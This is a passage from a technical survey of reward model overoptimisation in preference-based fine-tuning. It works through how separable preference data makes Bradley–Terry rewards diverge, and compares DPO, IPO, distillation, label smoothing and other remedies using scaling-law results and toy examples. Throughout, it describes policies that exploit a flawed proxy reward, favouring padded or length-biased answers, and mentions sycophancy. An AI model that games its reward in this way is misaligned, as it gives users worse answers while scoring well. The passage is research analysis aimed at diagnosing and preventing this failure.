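The true reward can rise and then fall only if there are at least three possible answers, because with two, optimisation either helps or harms from the start. Suppose the reference policy gives the correct answer 59% of the time, a short wrong answer with φ = (0, 0) 40% of the time, and the padded answer 1% of the time. The true reward is 5 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, so the reference policy's expected true reward is 2.95.

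| Reward weights | Highest expected true reward at any β | β at which it occurs | KL there | Expected true reward at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 5 | approaching 0 | 0.53 | 4.85 |
| t = 1 | 5 | approaching 0 | 0.53 | 4.95 |
| t = 10 | 4.19 | 3.4 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| t = 100 | 3.64 | 9.1 | 0.21 | 0.000004 |

At t = 10, light optimisation mostly replaces short wrong answers with correct ones. Stronger optimisation replaces both with padded answers, and once β is below about 1.7, the policy is worse than the reference.

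The first three columns of numbers describe the curve of true reward against KL, which depends only on the direction of the weights. Doubling all the rewards at t = 10 would move the best β from 3.4 to 6.9 but leave the policy there, its KL and its true reward of 4.19 unchanged. With β fixed, rescaling only moves an exact optimiser along the curve, so a developer who could measure the true reward could undo the scale effect by tuning β. The drop from 5 to 3.64 comes from the direction of the weights, so no choice of β would recover it.

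Shapira and colleagues give a general formula for such shifts. KL-penalised training makes undesirable outputs more common exactly when g and exp(r/β) have a positive covariance under the reference policy, where g is 1 for an undesirable output and 0 otherwise. For large β, this means that undesirable outputs become more common if their average reward is higher than that of other outputs. At t = 10, wrong answers have an average reward of 0.32 and correct ones 6.89, so wrong answers become rarer at first. As β falls, the exponential gives more weight to the highest rewards, and a rare output with a very high reward can reverse the covariance's sign. For best-of-n, the (n − 1)th power of the output's reward quantile replaces the exponential. Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false beliefs, and stress that optimisation amplifies a bias already present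 in the reward rather than creating one.

A faulty reward can produce outcomes other than improvement followed by decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* summarises an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), which describes four possible outcomes for inference-time methods: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. The ridge weights produce steady improvement, and the weights at t = 10 produce improvement followed by decline.

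### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such curves for language models. Measuring the true reward with human annotators would have taken too many labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, which they called the gold reward model. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised policies against each proxy, by PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with both models. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

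With d for the square root of KL(π ‖ π_init), where π_init is the initial policy, the gold scores fit two simple formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats of KL), and it then predicted new scores well up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They warn that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

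Gold scores on individual questions do not follow the smooth curve of the averages. For example, the policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers, according to a 12-million-parameter proxy, was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

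Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and their coefficients changed smoothly with size. More data also helped, but the coefficients varied less regularly with the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the experiment yielded no explicit law for dataset size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL at the peak.

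The KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It made training settle at a smaller KL, but the gold score at a given KL was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. An exact optimiser would behave the same way, since β only determines which point on the curve it reaches.

### Whether separation caused the decline

Gao and colleagues did not isolate separation as a cause, but their labelling method could have allowed it. They always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as the winner, however small the difference. A proxy that could reproduce the gold ranking would therefore have ranked every training pair correctly, and its likelihood would have had no finite maximiser. Sampling the labels from the gold model's probabilities would sometimes have made the lower-scoring answer win. They tried this too, but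 found the results noisier.

They also removed most of the effect of reward scale. They rescaled each proxy's scores after the experiments, using labels that included the gold model's confidence, because deterministic labels had made the proxies' probabilities miscalibrated. Rescaling cannot affect best-of-n. The main reinforcement-learning runs used no KL penalty and trained the policy with Adam, which is largely insensitive to the scale of the loss. The decline in the gold score must therefore come mainly from how the proxies ranked outputs rather than from the size of their rewards.

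Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the training data. They give the example of a training set in which longer answers are always better, from which the proxy learns that length is always good. With deterministic labels, the preferred answer in such a dataset would never be the shorter one, so length alone would separate the data at least quasi-completely. Gao and colleagues don't connect the example with the likelihood. Random noise in the proxy could not explain the decline by itself. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent normal noise, and the gold reward were also normal, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher expected gold score.

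The effect of model size is evidence against separation as the main cause. A larger proxy can usually fit a given dataset more easily, so if perfect fits alone did the damage, larger proxies should do worse. They did better, perhaps because their features were better. The experiment also included a small test of longer training. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, whereas one pass over 8,000 did much better. But the validation loss after four passes was 0.684, barely below the 0.693 of a model with zero weights. Those proxies had learned so little that the test provides almost no evidence about what happens when margins become large.

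*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores. Smaller models, and models with a smaller KL budget, extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not prevent overoptimisation.

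*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) comes closer to separation. It describes overoptimisation as a failure in which the Bradley–Terry model's preference probabilities converge to 1, citing among others Hong and colleagues, who study reward models with trainable features. The paper adds a KL term to the reward model's own loss, proves that the optimum is then finite, and concludes that this is guaranteed to prevent overoptimisation. That conclusion is too strong if overoptimisation means a fall in the true objective, because a finite optimum limits the scale of the estimate but does not ensure that its direction is good. The ridge estimate with λ = 0.01 is also finite, at (7.22, 3.36), yet in the two-answer example with β = 1 it still gives odds of about 4,000 to 1 in favour of the padded answer.

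Ackermann and colleagues connect excessive reward gaps with inaccuracy. Suppose the true rewards of two similar answers can differ by at most m, but the learned rewards differ by more than K, where K is larger than m. If such pairs make up a share p of those the policy produces, the learned reward's expected Bradley–Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

2p[σ(K) − σ(m)]²

In the running example, m is 0 for two equally correct answers one unit apart in length. At t = 100 the learned gap is 4.57, so the bound is 0.48 per pair. The actual excess is 1.60, and it grows with the weight on length, while the bound cannot exceed one half. Their remedy penalises the size of the policy gradient, which steers training towards regions where the reward changes slowly. It outperformed a KL penalty in their experiments. The theory assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise,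 which language models do not have, and it does not rule out convergence to a flat region where the reward is wrong.

Another approach accounts for uncertainty in the weights. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites a 2023 proof that a policy trained on the maximum likelihood reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant outputs. A pessimistic estimate scores each output by the lowest reward that is plausible given the data. In the running example, the 5% criterion used earlier gives lower limits of 3.48 for the weight on correctness and −2.94 for the weight on length. The pessimistic reward is then 3.48 for the correct answer and 6 × (−2.94) = −17.6 for the padded one. Separation does no harm here, because it removes only the upper limits on these weights. However, a correct answer as long as the padded one would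 score −14.2, so the policy would avoid length even where length is harmless.

### When rewards are too small

Shrinking the weights also weakens the reward's effect on the policy. With λ = 100, the ridge weights are about (0.40, 0.005). Their ratio is excellent, but in the three-answer example with β = 1, the optimal policy gives the correct answer only 68% of the time, up from 59%. Lowering β to 0.1 raises this to 99%. Small rewards therefore don't matter to an exact optimiser if the developer adjusts β, but actual training takes a limited number of noisy steps.

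Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study how fast the policy learns. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward over the policy's answers to a prompt, which equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two such answers. When this variance is low, the gradient of the objective is small and stays small for a long time. They prove that the time the policy needs to raise its expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Halving every reward divides the variance by four, which makes this minimum time about 1.6 times as long, other things being equal.

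Accuracy does not protect against this, because it depends only on how the reward model ranks answers. Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models, using another reward model as the ground truth. One ranked every pair as the ground truth did but gave the answers similar scores, with a variance of only 0.11. The true reward rose much more slowly under it than under a model with a variance of 0.63 that ranked only 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. After one pass over the prompts, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. For the first couple of passes, some learned rewards raised the true reward more than training on the ground truth did. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner with learned rewards and sometimes fell.

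These results do not justify letting the weights diverge. Razin and colleagues put all their rewards on a common scale before comparing them, so the differences in variance came from how each model spread its rewards over the policy's likely answers. In preliminary experiments, multiplying the rewards by a constant did not change the trends. Razin and colleagues suggest that when the variance is low, noise may dominate the estimated gradient, and multiplication amplifies the noise along with the signal. Scaling all the rewards down is therefore less of a problem than using rewards that barely distinguish the answers the policy actually gives.

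High variance can also come from a feature with the wrong weight. In the three-answer example, the reward variance under the reference policy is 2.7 with the ridge weights and 24.9 with the weights at t = 100, but the weights at t = 100 lead to a far worse policy. Larger reward gaps also speed up harmful changes. In the two-answer example, if the policy has one adjustable score per answer and follows the exact gradient without a KL penalty, the time it takes for the padded answer's probability to rise from 1% to 50% is inversely proportional to the reward gap. This rise is about three times as fast with the weights at t = 100 as with those at t = 10.

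## 2023 to 2026: one-sided labels and losses with a finite optimum

In 2023, research on language models took up the divergence as a failure of the KL penalty. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) considers two outputs, where annotators always prefer the first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference probability of 1 implies an infinite reward gap. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies the reference odds of the rejected output by exp(−gap/β). With an infinite gap, this factor is zero for every finite β, so the policy never produces the rejected output.

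Labels can be unanimous even when annotators' preferences are divided. If 80% of annotators would choose the first output, a single label still gives an observed frequency of either 100% or 0%. Three annotators all agree 52% of the time, and ten all agree 11% of the time. Unanimous results are normal in language-model datasets because they contain many outputs and few labels for each.

If the preference is certain, the infinite gap is the correct Bradley–Terry estimate, and more labels would not change it. However, the gap is a doubtful measure of how much better an output is. Every annotator might prefer an answer to the same answer with a spelling mistake, although the improvement is tiny. If the gap is infinite only because the pair has one label, it is an estimation error that more labels would probably correct. The running example contains both cases, since the choices about correctness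 are nearly certain and the choice about length is equally likely to go either way. No single label distinguishes the two cases, but 99 labels are about correctness and only one is about length.

In practice, reward models learn gaps that are well short of infinite. Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting is crucial because finite gaps keep the final policy close to the reference policy. They use it to explain why reinforcement learning with a separate reward model may be more robust than training the policy directly on preferences.

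### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is such a method. It starts from the formula for the KL-penalised optimum and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Every policy that gives positive probability to the same outputs as the reference is therefore optimal for some reward, and its own probabilities determine that reward up to a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, which becomes, for one pair,

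−log σ(βh), where h = log[π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − log[π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)]

The quantity h is how far training has moved the log odds of the preferred output against the rejected one, and βh is the margin. On separable pairs, the loss keeps falling as h rises, and β only sets how large h must be to reach a given loss. A loss of 0.01 on a pair requires a margin of 4.6, which takes h = 46 at β = 0.1 and h = 4.6 at β = 1.

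Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyze the case where each output has its own free parameter and appears in only one pair. The loss reaches its lower limit of zero exactly when the probability of every rejected output goes to zero and every preferred output keeps some positive probability. They consider this setting close to practice because datasets have one or a few labels per pair and policies have billions of parameters. They add that β can limit how fast training approaches this degenerate solution but cannot make it approach a different one.

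This condition does not make the preferred outputs likely. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred output a probability of 30%, the rejected output 30%, and a third output that never appears in the data 40%. At β = 1, a policy that gives them 99%, 0.1% and 0.9% respectively has a DPO loss of 0.001. A policy that gives the preferred output 0.1%, the rejected output one in a billion, and the unseen output the remaining 99.9% has a lower loss, 0.000001, even though it almost never produces the preferred output.

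Gradient descent can reach such policies. Fisch and colleagues analyse a policy that draws each word independently from the same distribution, and prove that training on one pair steadily lowers an upper bound on the preferred output's probability. With a vocabulary of five words, for example, "the answer is four" might be preferred to "the answer is five". The outputs differ in one word, so training raises the score of "four", lowers that of "five" by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. When all scores are zero, the preferred sentence has a probability of 0.16%. When "four" has a score of 3 and "five" a score of −3, the preferred sentence is 403 times as likely as the rejected one, but its own probability has fallen to 0.007%, while "four four four four" has a probability of 57%. Pairs of similar outputs degrade faster than pairs of very different ones, so a developer who stops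 early enough for the similar pairs may underfit the rest.

### Distilling a reward model into the policy

Fisch and colleagues propose to bring the separate reward model back. A developer fits it to the preferences and then trains the policy to reproduce its reward gaps, by minimising

[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − βh(y₁, y₂)]²

over pairs of outputs, which no longer need labels. They call this distillation. If the pairs cover every prompt and every output, the policy that minimises this loss also maximises the usual KL-penalised objective. The reward model returns finite numbers, so the target for h is finite too.

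That argument moves the divergence to the reward model's training. On separable pairs, the reward model's gaps are finite only because training stopped or a penalty limited them. In the last section's two-answer example, exact distillation from the reward model at t = 100 would give the same policy as before, with odds of 800,000 to 1 for the padded answer. Distillation does let a developer use the penalties available for reward models, which pure DPO does not.

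Since one reward model may be wrong, Fisch and colleagues also use several, and seek the policy whose smallest improvement over the reference, across those models, is largest. They show that, among the policies optimal for each reward model, this is the one closest to the reference, measured by KL(π_ref ‖ π). In training, they approximate this by adding that divergence to the distillation loss.

For their main experiment, they trained an oracle reward model on human comparisons of summaries, relabelled the data with it, and selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. The oracle tended to favour longer summaries, so the sets in which shorter summaries usually won were harder. When longer summaries won at most half the time, every method with distillation earned a higher oracle reward than DPO, and an ensemble of five reward models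 with different length biases generally did best. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. Adding the divergence to DPO without distillation did not improve on the distillation methods.

Length alone could not have separated any of these datasets, because at least 20% of the pairs in each had the opposite length preference. The experiment therefore tests robustness to a misleading feature rather than to infinite reward gaps. On a helpfulness dataset with no added bias, the gain was small. A language-model judge preferred the ensemble method's answers in 49.7% of cases and DPO's in 46.9%.

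### Testing losses on separable pairs

A developer can also keep the reward model and replace the logistic loss. A convex loss has a finite optimum on any dataset if it rises without limit as the margin goes to plus or minus infinity. Moving the parameters far enough in any direction that changes a margin then makes some pair's loss arbitrarily large, and the other pairs' losses cannot offset this because they are bounded below.

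| Loss | Loss of a pair with margin m | Lowest at | Weights in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−m)) | no finite margin | diverge |
| Logistic with a margin γ | log(1 + exp(γ − m)) | no finite margin | diverge |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | every m ≥ 1 | any with w₁ ≥ 1 and w₂ ≥ 1 |
| Squared, with target c | (m − c)² | m = c | (c, c) |
| Label smoothing | (1 − ε) log(1 + exp(−m)) + ε log(1 + exp(m)) | m = log[(1 − ε)/ε] | (2.2, 2.2) at ε = 0.1 |

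Subtracting a margin γ inside the logistic loss makes the problem slightly worse. The loss still falls as the reward gap grows, so the weights still diverge. The prediction error at a large gap is about exp(γ) times what it was, so training makes each gap about γ larger than it would otherwise be. With γ = 1, gradient flow takes the weight on length in the running example to 5.55 at t = 100, instead of 4.57. The modified loss keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption that annotators disagree less as the gap grows, but they would now be evenly split at a gap of γ instead of zero.

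The hinge loss has finite optima, but they can be arbitrarily large. The loss is zero once every margin is at least 1, so (1, 1), (5, 1) and (8, 8) are all optimal. Gradient descent from zero with small steps stops near (1, 1), where the gradient vanishes, but a run that starts at larger weights with zero loss stays there. Adding a ridge penalty and shrinking it toward zero would select the optimum with the smallest norm, which is the maximum-margin solution. The hinge loss does not model label noise. When two labels conflict, it penalizes the shortfall in each margin without estimating how often annotators disagree.

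Label smoothing replaces each observed choice with a mixture that puts weight 1 − ε on the choice and ε on its reverse. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability of the observed choice is 1 − ε, so the best margin is log 9, or about 2.2, at ε = 0.1 and about 4.6 at ε = 0.01. This treats every label as equally unreliable.

Label smoothing gives a finite optimum because it penalizes predictions more confident than 1 − ε, whatever the reason for the confidence. Modeling annotators' errors directly would not. If an annotator reports the opposite of their preference with probability ε, the observed choice has probability ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m). For ε below one half, this still rises with m, so the likelihood has no finite maximum on separable pairs.

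The squared loss and label smoothing both give correctness and length exactly the same weight, which is the maximum-margin direction, so neither improves the direction of the weights. With label smoothing at ε = 0.1, the fitted model predicts a 99% chance that the answer that is one unit less correct and three units longer will be preferred. In the two-answer example, the optimal policy at β = 1 favours the padded answer by about 600 to 1, whereas ordinary maximum likelihood stopped at t = 1 gave that answer a probability of 0.2%.

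Tuning ε helps only a little. In the running example, the true rate at which choices go against the better answer is 0.7% for correctness, while for length neither answer is better, so no single ε suits both. The best compromise, about 1.2%, gives an expected loss of 6.33 on 100 new pairs, compared with 4.88 for a well-chosen ridge penalty. In a larger dataset, pairs that trade length against correctness could correct the direction.

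### Identity preference optimisation

Azar and colleagues arrive at the squared loss by changing what the policy maximises. Their objective is the expected value of Ψ(p) minus the KL penalty. Here p is the probability that annotators prefer the policy's output to one from a fixed comparison policy μ, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, setting Ψ(p) to the log odds, log[p/(1 − p)], gives the objective of both DPO and reinforcement learning on the true reward. The log odds grow without limit as p approaches 1. Raising p from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to them, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31.

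Identity preference optimisation (IPO) takes Ψ(p) = p, so the two improvements count as 0.1 and 0.009. An output's reward is now its average chance of beating an output from μ, which lies between 0 and 1. The KL-penalised optimum therefore multiplies the reference odds between two outputs by at most exp(1/β). *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) likewise contrasts DPO's implicit reward, which is unbounded and can dominate the KL term, with IPO's preferences, which are bounded.

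The loss for a labelled pair follows from treating the label as a noisy measurement. In the order preferred, rejected, the label is 1 and the target for h is 1/β. In the reverse order, the label is 0 and the target is 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives

½[(h − 1/β)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²)

and the last term does not depend on the policy. The best h is therefore 1/(2β), so the margin βh is one half for every pair when all the targets can be met at once. β again controls how far the policy moves.

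Suppose there are two outputs, the reference policy is uniform, and one output is always preferred. The optimal IPO policy then gives the preferred output a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 51% at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. DPO gives it 100% at all three values. Azar and colleagues also trained policies on three outputs, a, b and c, with one label per pair, preferring a to b, a to c and b to c. For every β they tried, DPO had converged to always producing a after 18,000 steps of Adam. With a strong penalty (large β), IPO stayed near the reference. These are toy problems, and Azar and colleagues leave tests on language models to future work.

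IPO requires labels to be correct on average but does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) summarises this by calling IPO free of a preference model. If one pair has many labels and 80% favour the same output, the margin that minimises the sampled loss is 0.8 × ½ − 0.2 × ½ = 0.3. With a single label, the margin is ½ even if the true preference is 50%. The loss limits the damage from one random choice but treats it the same as a choice that reflects a real preference.

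A finite h also does not determine the individual probabilities. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), IPO keeps the ratio of the two outputs' probabilities near its reference value but does not keep each probability near its own. Both can fall almost to zero with their ratio preserved while the remaining probability moves to an unseen output. Azar and colleagues prove that the optimum is unique if the compared outputs cover everything the reference policy can produce, and they give an example with infinitely many optima when one output is missing. No dataset comes close to covering all the outputs of a language model.

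A perfect IPO fit may leave the rejected output more likely than the preferred one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that this happens whenever the reference policy's log odds favour the rejected output by more than 1/(2β). At β = 1, IPO multiplies the odds of the preferred output by 1.65, so if the rejected output was twice as likely as the preferred one before training, it is still 1.2 times as likely afterwards. Whether this is a defect depends on the aim. Any policy trained with a binding KL penalty sometimes keeps a strong preference of the reference policy.

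Fisch and colleagues raise the more serious objection that, even with consistent labels, additional evidence that a response is better can reduce its estimated advantage under IPO. Suppose the data contain two comparisons, a over b and b over c, and the reference policy is indifferent. IPO with a target of c₀ for each gap places a above c by 2c₀. Now add a third comparison, in which a beats c. It confirms the order, but its target is only c₀, so the least-squares solution reduces the gap between a and c to 4c₀/3. In their small experiments, adding the divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π) to DPO also gave finite optima and did not noticeably have this effect.

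### Iterative Data Smoothing

Fixed targets ignore how much evidence supports a preference. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, designed a method that accounts for the amount of evidence. Their motivating example has three outputs with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first output with the second 1,000 times and with the third once. The third output has a 27% chance of winning its one comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood places its reward infinitely far above the first output's, and a policy trained without an effective KL penalty always produces the third output and earns a true reward of 0.

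The method gives each recorded choice a soft label q, which starts at 1, and alternates between two updates:

1. Move the reward model's weights one step towards the current labels, w ← w + a Σ (qᵢ − σ(w·dᵢ)) dᵢ, where a is the learning rate.
2. Move each label part of the way to the reward model's own prediction, qᵢ ← (1 − s)qᵢ + s σ(w·dᵢ), where s is between 0 and 1.

All labels move at the same rate s, but a reward gap moves faster when more comparisons bear on it. For a frequent comparison, the reward reaches a good estimate while the labels are still close to 1. For a rare one, the label falls towards one half before the reward has moved far, and training then stops moving the reward. Zhu and colleagues therefore compare the method to pessimism, since an output with little evidence keeps a reward near its starting value. The method implicitly assumes that rare comparisons are less reliable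 than common ones. This is sensible when rare choices are random, but the method also discounts a rare comparison that is correct and important.

In the linear model, one can calculate where the updates end. Take very small steps from w = 0. Each pair's difference qᵢ − σ(w·dᵢ) drives both the weights and its own label, so at every moment

w = (a/s) Σ (1 − qᵢ) dᵢ

The updates stop when every label equals the model's prediction. Substituting qᵢ = σ(w·dᵢ) gives (s/a)w = Σ (1 − σ(w·dᵢ)) dᵢ, the equation for the ridge estimate with λ = s/a. In the running example with s = a, the weights settle at (3.35, 0.40). The correctness labels fall only to 0.97, and the length label to 0.60. Label smoothing uses the same ε for every pair, whereas this method in effect uses 3% for the well-supported pairs and 40% for the coin toss.

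Zhu and colleagues conclude instead, from a simplified system with one reward gap and one label for each pair of outputs, that the only resting point is a gap of 0 with a label of one half. If so, the estimate is good only for a time, and a developer must stop training before it decays. But their equations have a single resting point only if each output has been chosen at least once. When all the choices agree, the system is at rest wherever the label equals the predicted probability, as in the calculation above. When choices conflict, the simplified system gives the two sides mirror-image labels, whereas the published algorithm updates each recorded choice separately.

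They also explain why training a reward model for a single pass often works. If all outputs start with equal rewards, one full gradient step raises each output's reward in proportion to its wins minus its losses. An output with one comparison can therefore move by only one unit, however extreme its maximum likelihood estimate is.

In a simulation by Zhu and colleagues with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 outputs, the test loss of maximum likelihood eventually rose, while the loss of Iterative Data Smoothing fell until it converged. A policy optimised against the smoothed reward reached the highest true reward, unlike one optimised against the maximum likelihood reward. The simulation used a single random seed, and the results depend heavily on which choices the sample contains.

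They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on a public helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. A 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the ground truth. Its labels were sampled from the Bradley–Terry model, so the noise matched the assumption behind maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood began to overfit after one or two passes, while the smoothed loss kept falling. In reinforcement learning, the true reward declined after a few thousand steps with the maximum likelihood model but kept growing with the smoothed one.

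These experiments used s = 0.7, with new labels after each pass, and restored the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss at the end of each pass. The equivalence with ridge holds for small steps and fixed features, so it describes these experiments only approximately at best. Zhu and colleagues call rarely compared outputs the root cause of both overfitting and overoptimisation, but acknowledge that bias in the preference data may also contribute.

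### A Beta posterior for each pair

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, whose claim to prevent overoptimisation came up in the last section, gets a finite optimum by placing a prior on each pair's preference probability. Its reward model reads several example preferences before scoring an output, so users can change its standards without retraining it. For each output, it returns a score and a measure of confidence. A pair's two scores and two confidences define a Beta distribution over the preference probability, with mean μ = σ(score gap) and concentration κ. A larger κ means less uncertainty about that probability.

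The loss for a pair is

−E[log z] + λ KL(Beta(μκ, (1 − μ)κ) ‖ Beta(1, 1))

where z is the unknown probability of the observed choice and Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution. The expectation rewards confident predictions, as the logistic loss does. The KL term, which compares beliefs about one pair and has nothing to do with the KL penalty on the policy, charges for moving away from uniform. The gradient that holds the score gap back grows in proportion to 1/(1 − μ) as μ approaches 1, so for any fixed κ the optimum cannot lie at a probability of 1.

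To find the optimum, one can absorb the first term into the second. Multiplying the uniform density by z^(1/λ) gives, after rescaling, a Beta(1 + 1/λ, 1) distribution, and the loss equals λ times the KL divergence from that distribution plus a constant. It is lowest when the two distributions coincide, which happens at

κ = 2 + 1/λ and μ = (1 + 1/λ)/(2 + 1/λ)

With λ = 1, the optimal probability is 2/3, which is what ordinary Bayesian updating gives after one win. With λ = 0.1, it is 11/12, as if the annotator had made the same choice ten times. Choosing λ therefore means assuming how much evidence one label provides, and the same assumption applies to every pair.

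The theorem treats μ and κ as free for each pair, and in the running example a linear score can meet its condition exactly. At λ = 0.1, if the model can also set κ to 12 for every pair, every margin equals log 11 and the weights are (2.40, 2.40). Label smoothing at ε = 1/12 gives the same prediction and direction. In the two-answer example, the odds at β = 1 are about 1,600 to 1 for the padded answer. In training, the paper also divides λ by the number of example preferences, N, so the restraint weakens as N grows. With λ = 0.1 and N = 16, the optimal margin is log 161, or 5.1.

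In the experiments, the KL term mainly helped the model adapt to examples. The paper reversed a share of the example preferences and compared it with the share of new pairs on which the model followed the reversed preference. With 32 examples, the two shares differed by an average of 0.26 for a Bradley–Terry model trained with examples, 0.25 for the new loss without its KL term, 0.14 with a fixed KL term and 0.10 with the term divided by N. On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on the same preferences scored 70.2% without examples.

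The reward model was also used to train a small language model on mathematics. With λ = 0.1, accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 37.2% to 53.8%, compared with 51.4% for the Bradley–Terry reward and 50.4% for a program that checked the final answers. With λ = 0.5, which pulls the probabilities further from 1, accuracy reached only 50.2%.

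## 2025 to 2026: when the features are trained as well

The calculations so far held the features fixed and fitted only the final weights w. In practice, developers usually train the whole network, so the hidden state φ(x, y) changes along with w. The margin w·d can then grow because w or the feature difference d gets longer, or because the angle between them shrinks.

Training the features also makes separation easier. If a network is flexible enough to give every output its own score, the problem is the same as in Ford's setting. Only contradictory labels then stop the gaps between scores from growing, and only among the outputs they involve. For example, if a beat b, b beat c and c beat a, the three margins add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive.

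A ridge penalty on the final layer alone no longer keeps the reward gaps finite. Doubling every feature difference and halving w leaves the gaps unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter. Repeating this can bring the penalty close to zero for any set of gaps.

Penalising both layers does work. In the running example, suppose the layer beneath multiplies feature k by an adjustable scale sₖ and the final layer multiplies the result by aₖ, so the effective weight is wₖ = aₖsₖ. Since (a² + s²)/2 is at least |as|, with equality when a and s have the same size, the smallest penalty for an effective weight of wₖ is λ|wₖ|. Ridge on both layers therefore acts as an L1 penalty on the effective weights. At λ = 1 the effective weights are (4.58, 0), so length does not affect the reward.

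Without a penalty, the second layer delays the learning of rare features. The gradient of aₖ is proportional to sₖ, and the gradient of sₖ is proportional to aₖ, so a small effective weight grows at a rate proportional to its own size. If all four parameters start at 0.1, gradient flow brings the effective weight on correctness to 5 while the weight on length is still 0.013. With fixed features, the weight on length would have reached 0.64 by then. The weight on length does eventually reach 5, when the weight on correctness is 10.8, and both keep growing.

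### Growth in the hidden states

In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured where the growth occurs in large reward models. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters using the Bradley–Terry loss. The norm of the final layer stayed close to 1, its expected value at initialisation. In the two 3-billion-parameter models where they tracked the hidden states, the average distance between preferred and rejected outputs rose throughout training. The distances also became more spread out, with a long tail of pairs very far apart.

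They attribute the constant norm to the final layer's small gradient, which is the prediction error times d. Early in training d is small, because a language model's hidden states are concentrated in a few directions, and later the prediction error is small. The learning rate may matter as much. For the 3-billion-parameter models it peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and then fell linearly to zero, and one pass over the data took 400 steps. If the optimiser was Adam, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most, no weight could move much more than 0.0006 in a pass. A final layer with 3,072 weights could then change its norm by about 3%. The layers beneath have billions of weights whose small changes add up, so a developer who watches only the final layer's norm will not notice diverging rewards.

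To measure the effect on new data, Hong and colleagues used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the gold standard. They took 51,200 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses per prompt from a pool of 17 language models, and used ArmoRM to label the preferred response in each pair. As in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, these labels have no random noise, so the training data could be separable.

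The four held-out sets paired either the training prompts or new ones with responses from either the original 17 models or four new ones. Hong and colleagues call it overoptimisation when accuracy keeps rising on familiar data but stalls or falls on the other sets. In that case the reward model fails to generalise even before anyone optimises a policy against it.

### The batch sum-to-zero penalty

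Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds λ times the square of the mean reward to the Bradley–Terry loss, with the mean taken over both outputs of every pair in a batch. The table compares 3-billion-parameter models trained with and without it at λ = 0.001. The last three rows give Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

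| Held-out data | Llama, plain | Llama, penalised | Qwen, plain | Qwen, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, same response models (accuracy) | 84.8% | 84.9% | 85.0% | 85.4% |
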